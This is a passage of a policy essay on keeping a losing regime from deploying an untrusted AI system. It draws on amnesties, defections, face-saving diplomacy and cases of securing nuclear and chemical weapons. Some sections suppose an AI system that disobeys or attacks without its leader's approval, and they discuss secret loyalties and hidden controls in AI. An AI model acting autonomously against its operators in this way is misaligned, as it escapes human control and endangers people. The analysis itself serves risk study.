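| An amnesty he half believes | 70% |
| An amnesty he fully believes | 58% |
| The same amnesty, plus death for loyalists if the regime falls | 54% |
| The same amnesty, plus refuge abroad worth 30 to him if the regime survives | 44% |

The death threat adds little because the officer already expects to do badly if he stays loyal to a regime that falls. He is afraid of defecting from a regime that survives, and only the refuge abroad helps with that.

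An AI system can keep officers with a leader just by seeming likely to work. In the first section's example, an obedient system cut the chance of the leader's fall from 95% to 70%. Without an amnesty, this officer would abandon the leader if that chance were 95% but stay if it were 70%. If he believed an offer of amnesty, he would leave in either case.

The harder problem is that the chance of collapse depends on what other officers do. Suppose there are nine commanders, and each thinks the regime has a 20% chance of falling if he leaves alone, plus 10 points for each other commander who leaves. To defect, he needs to expect at least four of the other eight to join him if there is an amnesty, and at least seven if there isn't. The amnesty makes a joint defection much easier to start, but if each commander expects the others to stay, he sees only a 20% chance of collapse and stays too, even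 with the amnesty.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh draws on Ghana's coups to argue that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters hurry to capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. A regime can exploit this by keeping its officers from finding out what their colleagues think. In Iran, each branch of the armed forces has its own counterintelligence organisation, which answers to the supreme leader instead of the commanders, according to Persuasion's *Survival Over Defection*. Even disgraced commanders often stay in the system, hoping to regain favour.

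Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones were far more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of that link must arise because soldiers abandon regimes that already look doomed. *Why regime change did not happen in Iran*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites Egypt and Tunisia in 2011, where the armies dropped their presidents after concluding that they had no future with them. Both armies moved largely as a body, so no junior officer had to defect first. Yahya Jammeh's army chief likewise spoke for all his soldiers in refusing to fight. A mediator may therefore achieve more by persuading one commander whose troops will follow him than by leafleting the troops.

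### What amnesties have done in civil wars

The best statistical evidence comes from amnesties that governments offered to rebels. Dancy's *Deals with the Devil* (2018) uses data on all amnesties enacted during or after internal wars since 1946, and accounts for governments not granting them at random. Only amnesties enacted after the fighting had ended helped to resolve wars. Amnesties worked better as part of a peace agreement, and those that covered serious human rights violations had no observable pacifying effect.

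In the summary *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, Dancy counts 297 amnesty laws aimed at ending civil wars between 1945 and 2010. Governments passed 60% of them, about 180, while the fighting continued, often to tempt rebel soldiers away. These amnesties did not make wars more likely to end, and wars that had them tended to last longer. Dancy thinks this is because rebels see such an offer as a trick or a sign that the government is weakening. He also thinks forgiving atrocities creates moral hazard among future rebels.

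That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use an amnesty to break up a regime in the middle of a war, but Dancy measured only whether wars ended and whether they started again. An amnesty that persuaded a third of the fighters to go home could still count as a failure if the rest fought on, yet losing a third of his staff might cripple a leader trying to install an untrusted AI. The people in Dancy's data were also mostly rebels offered amnesty by their own government, while a dictator's officers would be getting the offer from his opponents or from foreigners.

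Dancy's results support leaving atrocities out of the offer, which is already common. Only 77 of the 297 amnesty laws he studied (26%) explicitly protected people who had committed serious violations. Mallinder (2018), using a separate dataset, found that 22% of amnesties granted immunity for international crimes, and stresses how much amnesties vary in their conditions and generosity.

Judging an amnesty by whether it ends a war can miss how many people accept it, as Uganda's case shows. Uganda's *Amnesty Act*, passed in 2000 while the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) was still fighting, covers any Ugandan who has taken part in armed rebellion since January 1986, including people who only collaborated with the fighters. According to Uganda's Amnesty Commission, applicants who give up rebellion for good and hand in their weapons receive a certificate and help with resettlement. By February 2026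 more than 28,340 people had received amnesty, 13,605 of them from the LRA, according to Nile Post's *Over 28,340 Former Insurgents Granted Amnesty Since 2000* (2026).

The LRA probably never had that many people in the field at once. It could lose so many because it kept abducting replacements, which is partly why steady losses did not destroy it. The abductions also make the amnesty's effect hard to isolate, since a kidnapped teenager had good reason to escape with or without an amnesty certificate. But the certificate gave him somewhere to go, and those who came home could tell the others that the amnesty was real. New Vision's *Pathways to peace* describes former rebels persuading comrades to surrender, and commission staff travelling to Kenya, Sudan and Congo to promote the law. Some senior commanders also accepted amnesty, but the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, did not.

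The promise of amnesty proved less reliable than it looked. Thomas Kwoyelo, an LRA commander whom Ugandan forces captured in 2009, applied for amnesty, but the authorities prosecuted him instead. In *Thomas Kwoyelo alias Latoni v Uganda* (2011), Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that this was discriminatory, since other people in similar circumstances had received their certificates. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2015, and in 2024 a Ugandan court sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The government also let the amnesty provisions lapse in 2012 and restored them a year later. Kwoyelo's victims had a strong claim to a trial, but a commander deciding whether to surrender would have learned that the Act's plain wording might not protect him.

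### Iraq and Venezuela

Before and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States told Iraqi soldiers how to avoid being attacked. American aircraft dropped nearly 32 million leaflets during the campaign, and officials emailed and phoned Iraqi commanders. In his ultimatum of 17 March, President Bush said that units that followed instructions could avoid attack, and warned that obeying orders would not excuse war crimes. This offer was narrower than an amnesty because it protected soldiers from American attack but promised nothing about their future.

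American planners had hoped that whole divisions would surrender in good order. Few did, but a great many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, later said that Iraqi generals had written to tell him they now worked for him. Nobody can say how many men the leaflets persuaded and how many fled from overwhelming force. The offer was at least aimed at people who could see an army coming and had good reason to think collapse was nearly certain.

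The Americans then badly damaged the credibility of any similar offer. On 23 May the American-led occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army. Its order denied severance pay to senior members of the ruling party and presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was one. The authority argued that the army had already dissolved itself by going home, but the Americans had asked it to do so. Some of the officers who lost their careers joined the insurgency. Bush had never promised them jobs, but an officer in another country who hears a similar appeal today could still look up what became of them.

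In Venezuela the offer came from a rival government, with no bombing campaign under way. In January 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom the United States recognised as interim president, promised amnesty to officers and officials who helped remove Nicolás Maduro. In February the American national security adviser, John Bolton, said Washington would consider lifting sanctions on senior officers who changed sides. Several hundred soldiers, mostly of low rank, crossed into Colombia, where many later complained that nobody had made plans for them.

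The senior officers were meant to turn against Maduro together. At dawn on 30 April Guaidó appeared outside an air base in Caracas with a small group of soldiers and called for an uprising. Bolton said that day that the defence minister, the head of the Supreme Court and the commander of the presidential guard had all agreed that Maduro must go. None of them moved against him. If Bolton was right, each may have been waiting for the others to move first, which can keep a whole group from defecting even when all its members are willing. Or they may have been deceiving the Americans.

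One senior official, the intelligence chief Manuel Cristopher Figuera, did break with Maduro and fled the country. On 7 May the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed on him that February. The reward was unusually credible because the United States controlled the sanctions and lifted them within a week, but it was also uncomfortable because the American government had accused his service of torture. Senior officers did not follow him in large numbers, and Maduro, who later refused exile himself, stayed in power for almost seven more years.

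### Trump's offer to the Revolutionary Guard

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a statement that day, President Trump offered "complete immunity" to police officers, soldiers and members of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime, if they laid down their weapons (CTV News, *Read US President Trump's statement on Iran in full*). He repeated the offer on 1 March and said the alternative was "certain death" (transcript in Senate Democrats, *President Trump Announces an Iran Attack Update*, 2026). A few days later he told Guard members that they would be "perfectly safe with total immunity" and urged Iranian diplomats to seek asylum, according to Business Standard.

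The offer appears to have achieved very little. Journal of Democracy found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guard. The Washington Examiner's *U.S. intelligence report suggests Iranian regime is not at risk* (2026) reported that, after twelve days of strikes, American intelligence agencies judged that the regime was in no danger of imminent collapse and still controlled the public. AP's *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S.* (2026) reported that the leadership had united around a core of generals and clerics by late August. Izadi (2026) argues that the war backfired, leaving the Guard more deeply entrenched in Iranian politics.

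A Guard officer had several reasons to doubt the offer. The Washington Institute notes that Washington gave no details about how to defect, and that neither the United States nor Israel publicly offered money or a safe place to go. If he put down his rifle in his barracks, American aircraft might still bomb the building, because pilots couldn't tell who had resigned. His family was also within reach of a state that, as Persuasion reports, goes to great lengths to track down even low-ranking deserters and bring them back by force.

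An officer also had to consider who was promising immunity, and from what. Trump could promise him that American forces wouldn't shoot him and American courts wouldn't charge him, but Trump could not bind the next Iranian government. The regime had massacred tens of thousands of protesters in December and January, according to the Washington Institute, and many officers must have feared the relatives of the dead more than any American. An immunity that covered those killings would also be the kind that had no pacifying effect in Dancy's data.

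Trump's own conduct also gave officials and soldiers reason to doubt his promise. Within about a day of the "perfectly safe" remark, he wrote that there would be no deal except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". He also insisted on having a say in who would lead Iran next. The commitment problem is at its worst between enemies at war, so people under bombardment have even more reason than rebels to suspect a trick. A later Washington Institute article, *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause*, argues that American policy deepened ordinary Iranians' sense of abandonment. That policy is unlikely to have made insiders trust Washington more.

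By the officer's calculation, the offer fell far short. If he gave it a one-in-four chance of being kept, changing sides would be worth 30 to him after a collapse, and he would defect only if he thought collapse more than 78% likely. Trump's own intelligence agencies believed no collapse was imminent. The threat of "certain death" for those who stayed could have lowered the 78% threshold only slightly, and only if he thought defecting would spare him.

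Bombing may not be the main reason the offer failed. The Guard is wealthier and more ideological than most armies, and Venezuelan generals turned down a similar deal in peacetime. The Iraqi appeal also came from an attacking enemy, but it reached soldiers who expected the regime to fall. The comparison suggests that an offer made during an attack works mainly on people who already think the war is lost, which makes it hard to tell how much difference the offer itself made.

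### The people who hold access to the AI

If a losing leader tries to enlist an untrusted AI system, the insiders who matter most are the engineers who install it, the operators of its data centres, and the officers who hold passwords to the weapons and networks it would control. Nobody has offered such people amnesty in this situation, so the rest of this section is inferred from amnesties offered to soldiers and rebels.

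In some ways engineers are promising targets. Few will have killed anyone, they know better than the leader how unreliable the system is, and they can earn a living in another country, which a Guard colonel mostly can't. Suppose refuge abroad is worth 50 to an engineer even if the regime survives, compared with 30 for the officer in the table. If she were also offered amnesty, she would leave once she thought the regime had more than about a 29% chance of collapsing. She may not need to guess what her colleagues will do.

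A serious offer to an official who built or operates the regime's AI system would start with a specific request, such as refusing to connect the system to weapons, or telling outsiders which model the regime has and where it runs. It would promise not to prosecute her for building or operating the system, but would exclude atrocities. It would include visas, a job and transport for her family, since a regime can punish relatives who stay behind, and a safe way to make contact before she commits. Most of the money should go to protecting her if the regime survives. A foreign government can provide visas and jobs itself, just as Washington could lift its own sanctions on Cristopher Figuera, whereas a pardon depends on a government that doesn't yet exist.

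Even well-designed terms can fail, as happened in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the power to take Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country for interviews. When the war began four months later, the inspectors had not interviewed a single scientist abroad. The government watched its scientists closely, and a scientist who left would probably have had to leave parents or cousins behind.

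Outsiders should also be careful about asking an engineer to leave a hidden control in the system. A secret switch for a foreign government resembles the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and a leader who discovers one may shoot the engineer and install a worse system. It is safer to ask engineers to refuse, leave or give information.

Offering amnesty works less well when the leader needs fewer people. Suppose each person he needs has a 20% chance of accepting the offer, and that losing any one of them would stop him. The chance that at least one accepts is 89% if he needs ten people, 49% if he needs three, and 20% if he needs only one. These figures assume that people decide independently and that he can't replace them. In practice he would choose the most loyal people, watch them closely and pay them well, and if he needed only one engineer, he could probably find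 a relative to do the job.

Outsiders can partly compensate by spending much more on each person when they have three people to persuade instead of three thousand. But they have to know who the three are and reach them before the system is running. An army that deserts a month late can still bring down a regime, but if an engineer leaves a month late, after giving the system its passwords and permission to act alone, her departure removes the person most likely to know how to switch it off. The offer should then reward her for staying in contact and helping to shut it down.

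## Letting a government back down without humiliation

Exile and amnesty both offer people a way out of a regime. A leader who is losing a confrontation, but who could survive in office if it ended today, instead needs a way to stop that he can explain to his generals and voters without losing power. In one respect this is easier to arrange than exile, because he keeps his army and police and can protect himself if the other side cheats. However, his enemies have to accept that he stays in office.

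### The golden bridge

Sun Tzu, the Chinese military writer traditionally dated to around the fifth century BC, told commanders who had surrounded an army to leave it an outlet and not to press a desperate enemy too hard. The purpose was tactical. Elsewhere in *The Art of War* he recommends putting your own soldiers where they can't escape, because they fight hardest there. Du Mu, a ninth-century commentator, explains that the outlet should make the enemy believe there is a road to safety, so that he loses the courage of despair and you can then crush him.

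Vegetius, a late Roman writer, credited the general Scipio with the advice to open a road for a fleeing enemy, and a character in Rabelais later recommends building him a bridge of silver. The negotiation expert William Ury popularised the "golden bridge" in *Getting Past No* (1991), where it means helping the other side to present a concession as its own success. The modern equivalent, the off-ramp, has to be real, unlike Du Mu's outlet, because if a government attacked an opponent on his way out, the next one would learn to stay and fight.

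### Why retreat is expensive

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on, so threats are informative, because a leader who was only bluffing would hesitate to incur them. But if both leaders incur large audience costs before either learns how determined the other is, each may prefer war to backing down.

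A dictator has an audience too, usually the generals and party chiefs who could remove him. For the losing leader in the earlier examples, keeping power is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. Fighting on with his own army is worth 5 to him, and using an untrusted AI that he thinks is as likely to obey as not is worth 15. Suppose he has promised victory on television and thinks he has a 10% chance of keeping power if he retreats. Retreat is then worth 10, so he prefers it to fighting on but prefers the AI to both. If a better story about the retreat raised his chance to 20%, he would retreat, even though he would still expect an 80% chance of losing power. The figures are invented, but they show how a small improvement in his chances can be enough to change his choice.

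### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to observe, because leaders who expect them avoid making empty threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) measured them by asking just over a thousand American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some respondents read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The empty threat lowered his standing with respondents by 16 percentage points, although American troops stayed at home in both versions. The penalty was larger when he had escalated further before backing down.

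Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, repeated the exercise with 2,226 Americans recruited online, split into six groups of about 370:

| What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened to intervene, then didn't | 29% |
| Threatened to intervene, then didn't, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene and did | 53% |
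| Promised to stay out, then intervened | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then intervened, citing new information | 51% |

The third row is the useful one for a mediator. A president who said he had learned that the fight was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed, did better than one who had never made a threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had earlier tested the same justification in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). They found 39% approval for the president who backed down with a reason and 33% for the one who stayed out from the start, a gap that could be due to chance. A good reason therefore probably removes the penalty for backing down, but it is doubtful that it leaves a leader better off than if he had never made the threat.

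The study presented it as fact that the president had new information and that the experts agreed with him, but a real president's opponents would dispute both. The online sample was also young, with 86% under 44.

Other studies suggest the effect isn't limited to one president or country. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Americans punished both Donald Trump and Barack Obama for going back on threats, and that either could soften the reaction by calling the retreat "in America's interest". Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked Chinese respondents about an imaginary clash with Japan. Their results suggest that Chinese leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation or stressing the damage war would do. American military threats risked making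 the public more hostile, so outside pressure may make it harder for a government to back down.

Trager and Vavreck (2011) note in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found a larger political penalty for retreating after fighting had begun, but no sign that displays of force beforehand increased it. If that is right, backing down does a leader the least political damage before the fighting starts, and a leader who is already losing a war no longer has that option.

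### Do these costs matter in real crises?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back down. Publics care more about the policy than about whether a leader keeps his word, and they resent a national humiliation whether or not he made a threat. Dictators who receive such threats don't reason about democratic voters in the way the theory requires.

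Snyder and Borghard's account of the Iran hostage crisis is persuasive. In April 1980 President Carter said that if new sanctions failed, he saw some sort of military action as the only next step. A week later he launched a rescue mission and aborted it. The public did punish him, with 72% rating him negatively on his ability to "get things done", but 65% thought the rescue should have come sooner. Voters wanted the hostages back and Iran punished, and Snyder and Borghard found nobody complaining directly that he had failed to carry out a threat.

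Snyder and Borghard also list excuses that let leaders back out of their own threats. A leader can say that the opponent's action wasn't quite the kind the threat covered, that the opponent conceded something elsewhere, or that a neutral party asked for restraint. A mediator can therefore save a leader's face more easily than Fearon's model implies, but this will do little for a leader whose public minds the defeat itself. The experiments can't show how often that is the case, because they hold the outcome fixed and vary only what the leader says.

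### How Kennedy and Khrushchev did it

In September 1962 Kennedy publicly pledged that the United States would act if the Soviet Union turned Cuba into an offensive base. When American spy planes found nuclear missiles there a month later, he told his advisers he should have said he didn't care. On 22 October he went on television to demand that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and to announce a naval blockade. He chose a blockade over an air strike partly because Soviet ships could turn back without anyone firing.

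In a private letter on 26 October, Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were close to obsolete and Kennedy was willing to remove them, but trading them in public would have looked like abandoning an ally under threat.

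President Kennedy publicly accepted Khrushchev's first letter. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiter missiles would be out of Turkey in four or five months, provided Moscow never mentioned the promise. He said Washington needed a commitment by the next day but insisted that this was not an ultimatum. Khrushchev accepted by radio on 28 October. When Dobrynin brought a letter that put the Turkish part of the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

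Kennedy could say that he had forced the missiles out in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, which he claimed he had no plans to do. Khrushchev could say that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and had obtained its protection. His account was weaker because he couldn't mention the secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, and Cuba was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him two years later. But the crisis was long over by then, and ending it is all a mediator would have needed to do.

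Kennedy also had a fallback. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that they had prepared for the UN secretary-general to propose the public trade, so that Kennedy could accept it from a neutral party. It is hard to say how much any of this influenced Khrushchev. The Americans had overwhelming force around Cuba and many more nuclear weapons, so he might have withdrawn the missiles for the non-invasion promise alone.

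### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants used, and announced that it had not targeted Pakistan's military and did not want to escalate.

That announcement offered Pakistan a way to back down, but Pakistan didn't take it. Pakistani officials reported dozens of civilian deaths, and the army, which dominates the country's politics, could hardly let the attack go unanswered. The two sides fought for four days with drones, missiles and shelling. On 10 May, after India had hit Pakistani air bases and Pakistan had fired at Indian ones, the two armies' operations chiefs agreed by phone to stop.

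By then each government could claim a success. India had struck deep inside Pakistan, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the nation that he had only paused the operation. Pakistan said it had shot down at least five Indian jets, and promoted its army chief to field marshal. India did not admit losing aircraft until 31 May, when its chief of defence staff confirmed losses but declined to say how many. Outsiders could not check most of these claims that week, so both publics could believe they had won.

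Trump, the mediator, made the ceasefire awkward by announcing it on social media before either government had and claiming the credit. Pakistan thanked him and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India has rejected outside mediation over Kashmir for decades, so its government spent the following weeks denying that any had occurred, while the opposition accused Modi of giving in to Washington. There were violations within hours, but the ceasefire took hold. The episode supports the method, though Pakistan accepted an exit only after it had hit back, and neither government was losing badly enough to be desperate.

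### The talks with Iran in 2026

The war with Iran is a harder test, because the United States and Israel killed the country's supreme leader on the first day. In March, Trump publicly offered immunity to the Revolutionary Guard while demanding unconditional surrender, which left Iran's government with no terms to accept.

By June the two sides were closer to a compromise. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), a memorandum due for signature on 19 June required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and would waive American sanctions without ending them permanently. The deal also reopened the Strait of Hormuz. These terms allowed Iran to say that it had kept its uranium, and Trump to say that he had neutralised it and could still restore sanctions.

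The ceasefire did not hold. Iran struck American military sites, Trump talked of finishing the job militarily, and each side accused the other of violations. On 29 June, Geo News' *Iran, US 'agree' to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the two sides had again agreed to halt attacks and that technical talks on the memorandum would continue. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* added that ships were to pass safely through the strait.

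Nearly five months later the war was still unresolved. *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (The Korea Times, 21 November 2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, asked for guarantees that Washington was serious and that an agreement would prevent further war. He also insisted on keeping enriched uranium in Iran. Trump said the Iranians wanted a deal, but not one he could accept. Qatari officials were still trying to narrow the gap.

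Araqchi's demand for guarantees fits a model in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018), where a country will accept a large cost for backing down only if it expects the peace to last. Trump gave Iran little reason to expect that. He said that he wanted a permanent deal, but also that he had already achieved "the ultimate regime change" by removing two sets of Iranian leaders and was dealing with a third (Arab News, *Qatari delegation visits Tehran for talks, Iranian official says*). On another occasion, he said that he was not seeking an agreement in any form, or a change of leadership, though it would be good if the latter happened (Reuters, relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa). He also said that the blockade of Iran's ports would continue, according to the Russian outlet Vestnik Kavkaza.

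The two governments disagree about where the uranium should be and whether Iran may ever be able to build a bomb, so tone alone doesn't explain the failure. Wording can hide a small disagreement on such questions, but June's wording hid this one for only a few days.

### How an off-ramp fails

An opponent may take a concession as proof that more pressure would win further concessions. Trump described Iran's interest in talks as evidence that it wanted a deal, and then held out for a better one. Secrecy protects the side that concedes, but it can mislead everyone else. Most Americans believed for years that Kennedy had won the Cuban missile crisis by firmness alone. So did most of his government, including Vice-President Lyndon Johnson, who did not know that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Johnson later had to decide how firm to be in Vietnam.

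Some leaders don't want to stop, and a face-saving exit is no use to one who thinks he is winning. During the 1962 border war between India and China, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru reportedly said that he would lose office if he gave up territory. Snyder and Borghard doubt that public opinion trapped him, because he was already a hawk, his position was secure, and he expected India to win. They also count Slobodan Milosevic and Saddam Hussein among leaders who preferred to fight and lose rather than give way without a fight. Better wording would not have made the terms bearable to such leaders.

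The last problem is publicity. About nine American officials knew of the promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles, and they kept it secret. In June 2026, however, American officials read the draft memorandum aloud to journalists before anyone had signed it, so Iran's negotiators had to defend each clause at home as Washington described it. Publicity also hardens the other side. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) presented foreign policy experts from several countries with a hypothetical crisis. The American experts were most confident that China would back down when the crisis was private. Hearing about Chinese public anger was more likely to make the experts favour a military response than a compromise.

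### A state about to release an untrusted AI

Suppose a government is losing a war and threatens to give an AI system control of its missiles and drones unless the enemy stops advancing. Its engineers have said they can't be sure the system will obey. Nobody has studied a case like this, so what follows extrapolates from older cases.

A leader can back down by saying that new tests have shown the AI system to be unsafe. This excuse is unusually good and may be true. It is the kind of justification that raised approval from 29% to 65% in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. Outsiders could help by supplying the tests, preferably through a neutral laboratory whose findings the leader's own generals would believe. Unlike Kennedy's story, the excuse reveals to the enemy that the threat was hollow, so the enemy should commit to halting before the leader gives it.

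The leader also has to give up something that the other side can see and that would take time to restore. Soviet intelligence could find out whether the Jupiter missiles had left Turkey, and putting them back would have taken months. But engineers could restart a disconnected AI system within a day. A better concession would be to pull back the weapons the system was meant to control, or to shut down its data centre while inspectors watch the power supply.

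A deadline is riskier here than it was in 1962. If the threat behind it is an attack on the data centre, the leader may decide to hand control to the AI system before he loses it. A deadline on something he wants, such as a ceasefire offer, would be safer.

Both sides should also expect something to go wrong during the talks. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Khrushchev's approval, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. An AI system that already had some authority could also attack without its leader's approval, and its operators might not be able to explain why. If the enemy assumed that the leader had ordered the attack, it would probably strike back. The two commands therefore need a direct line, like the one the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs used, and an understanding that one unexplained attack won't end the talks.

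Saving face doesn't help a leader if backing down returns him to a losing war. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles and still rule a superpower that nobody was invading. If a government gives up its AI while its army is collapsing, the leader's chance of keeping power may fall back to 5%, however well he explains the decision. For backing down to be worth more to him than the 15 he expects from the AI, the offer must also stop the enemy's advance at a ceasefire line he can hold. His enemies will find that hard to accept, since they are winning.

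## Keeping advanced AI from a collapsing regime

A leader who turns down every offer can gamble on an untrusted AI system only if he can obtain and run one. Denying him access also makes an exit more attractive, because it lowers his chance of winning if he stays. No government has yet had to remove advanced AI from a collapsing regime, but several have removed nuclear or chemical weapons from weak and failing states.

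### The Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left some 30,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries and about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that a failed coup in Moscow that August alarmed Congress. In November, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

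The programme received $8.79 billion up to 2012, or roughly $400 million a year (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). It helped destroy 902 intercontinental missiles, 155 heavy bombers and 33 submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons, and the programme improved security at 24 warhead storage sites.

All of this depended on Russia's consent, which it withdrew as it recovered. In October 2012 it refused to renew the agreement behind the programme, and the two governments kept only part of the work going. In December 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, its atomic energy company told American officials that it would no longer accept their help in protecting its sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). A government that lets foreigners into its weapons stores because it is short of money may shut them out once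 its finances recover.

Weapons scientists were harder to keep track of than the weapons. A July 1994 US embassy cable, published by the National Security Archive (2014), warned that staff at two Russian weapons laboratories had gone unpaid for three months. Western governments feared that these scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they paid them to do civilian research instead. The Pentagon says its programme found civilian work for more than 22,000 of them.

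The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that a similar programme at the US Department of Energy had exaggerated its results. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO, 2007) examined payments to about 6,450 scientists. More than half had never claimed any weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department had counted 350 new jobs at one institute that had employed 160 people, mostly part-time. GAO reported that after the audit the department checked all its past payments, cancelled two projects at an institute of possible concern and began winding down more than 50 others.

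The payments may still have helped. Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* used a survey to test whether Western aid made Russian scientists less likely to work for hostile states. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper, gives the main results for 602 physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran or Syria. Western grants significantly lowered that share, but Russian grants did not. However, scientists who won Western grants may already have differed from the rest, and people who say they would consider a job may not take it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to work as traders and handymen.

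### Uranium in Kazakhstan

In September 1993 Vitalii Mette, who ran a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan, told American diplomats that he had uranium to offer. In December a messenger brought one of them a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". Kassenova (2022) says in *Project Sapphire* that the uranium was enough for 20 bombs and had little protection. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, it came from a Soviet submarine project that ended in 1981, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it.

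The State Department immediately asked its embassy for more information, but Washington then took no further action for a month. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russia wasn't interested. In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans flew in secretly, with their own generators and food, and spent four weeks packing the uranium into 448 containers. Air force planes took it to the United States in November, fourteen months after Mette's first approach.

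The plan had no budget of its own, so three government departments shared the cost, and Kazakhstan received part of its payment as medical and computer equipment. Some of the civilians on the team discussed classified details over open phone lines, and the trucks slid on black ice on the way to the airport. The team found more uranium than the plant had declared, as well as empty canisters with addresses in Tehran, according to Transitions' *The ‘Sapphire’ File*. Since the operation, American and Kazakh experts have removed or diluted another 210 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

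### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment within weeks, so he had no nuclear programme when Libyans rose against him in 2011.

Libya's chemical weapons took much longer to eliminate. In January 2004 the country declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, and 1,390 tonnes of chemical weapons ingredients, according to the Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*. Libya soon destroyed its unfilled bombs but did not start destroying the mustard agent until October 2010. The equipment broke down in February 2011, just as the uprising began. By then Libya had destroyed 55% of the mustard agent and 40% of the ingredients, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported (OPCW 2011).

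So Gaddafi still had about 11 tonnes of declared mustard agent in a desert depot while he was fighting for his life. He also had an undeclared stock at two sites, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*. The undeclared agent brought the total to only 26.3 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*, but it was already loaded into shells and bombs. The declared agent, which inspectors had monitored for seven years, was in bulk and therefore harder to use.

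There is no evidence that Gaddafi used any of it. The declared stock was intact after the war, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Libyan chemical weapons stockpile intact* (2011). Libya's new government reported the hidden weapons itself within two weeks of his death. But in March 2011, as Western aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces, North Korea's government called Libya's disarmament a trick to prepare for an invasion.

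### Syria

Syria is the closest precedent, because Bashar al-Assad was fighting for survival when he agreed to disarm. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb his forces. In September Washington and Moscow agreed a plan to remove his chemical weapons. Assad declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients at roughly two dozen sites, and the last of it left the country nine months later, in June 2014, while the civil war continued. The United States neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea on a specially fitted ship.

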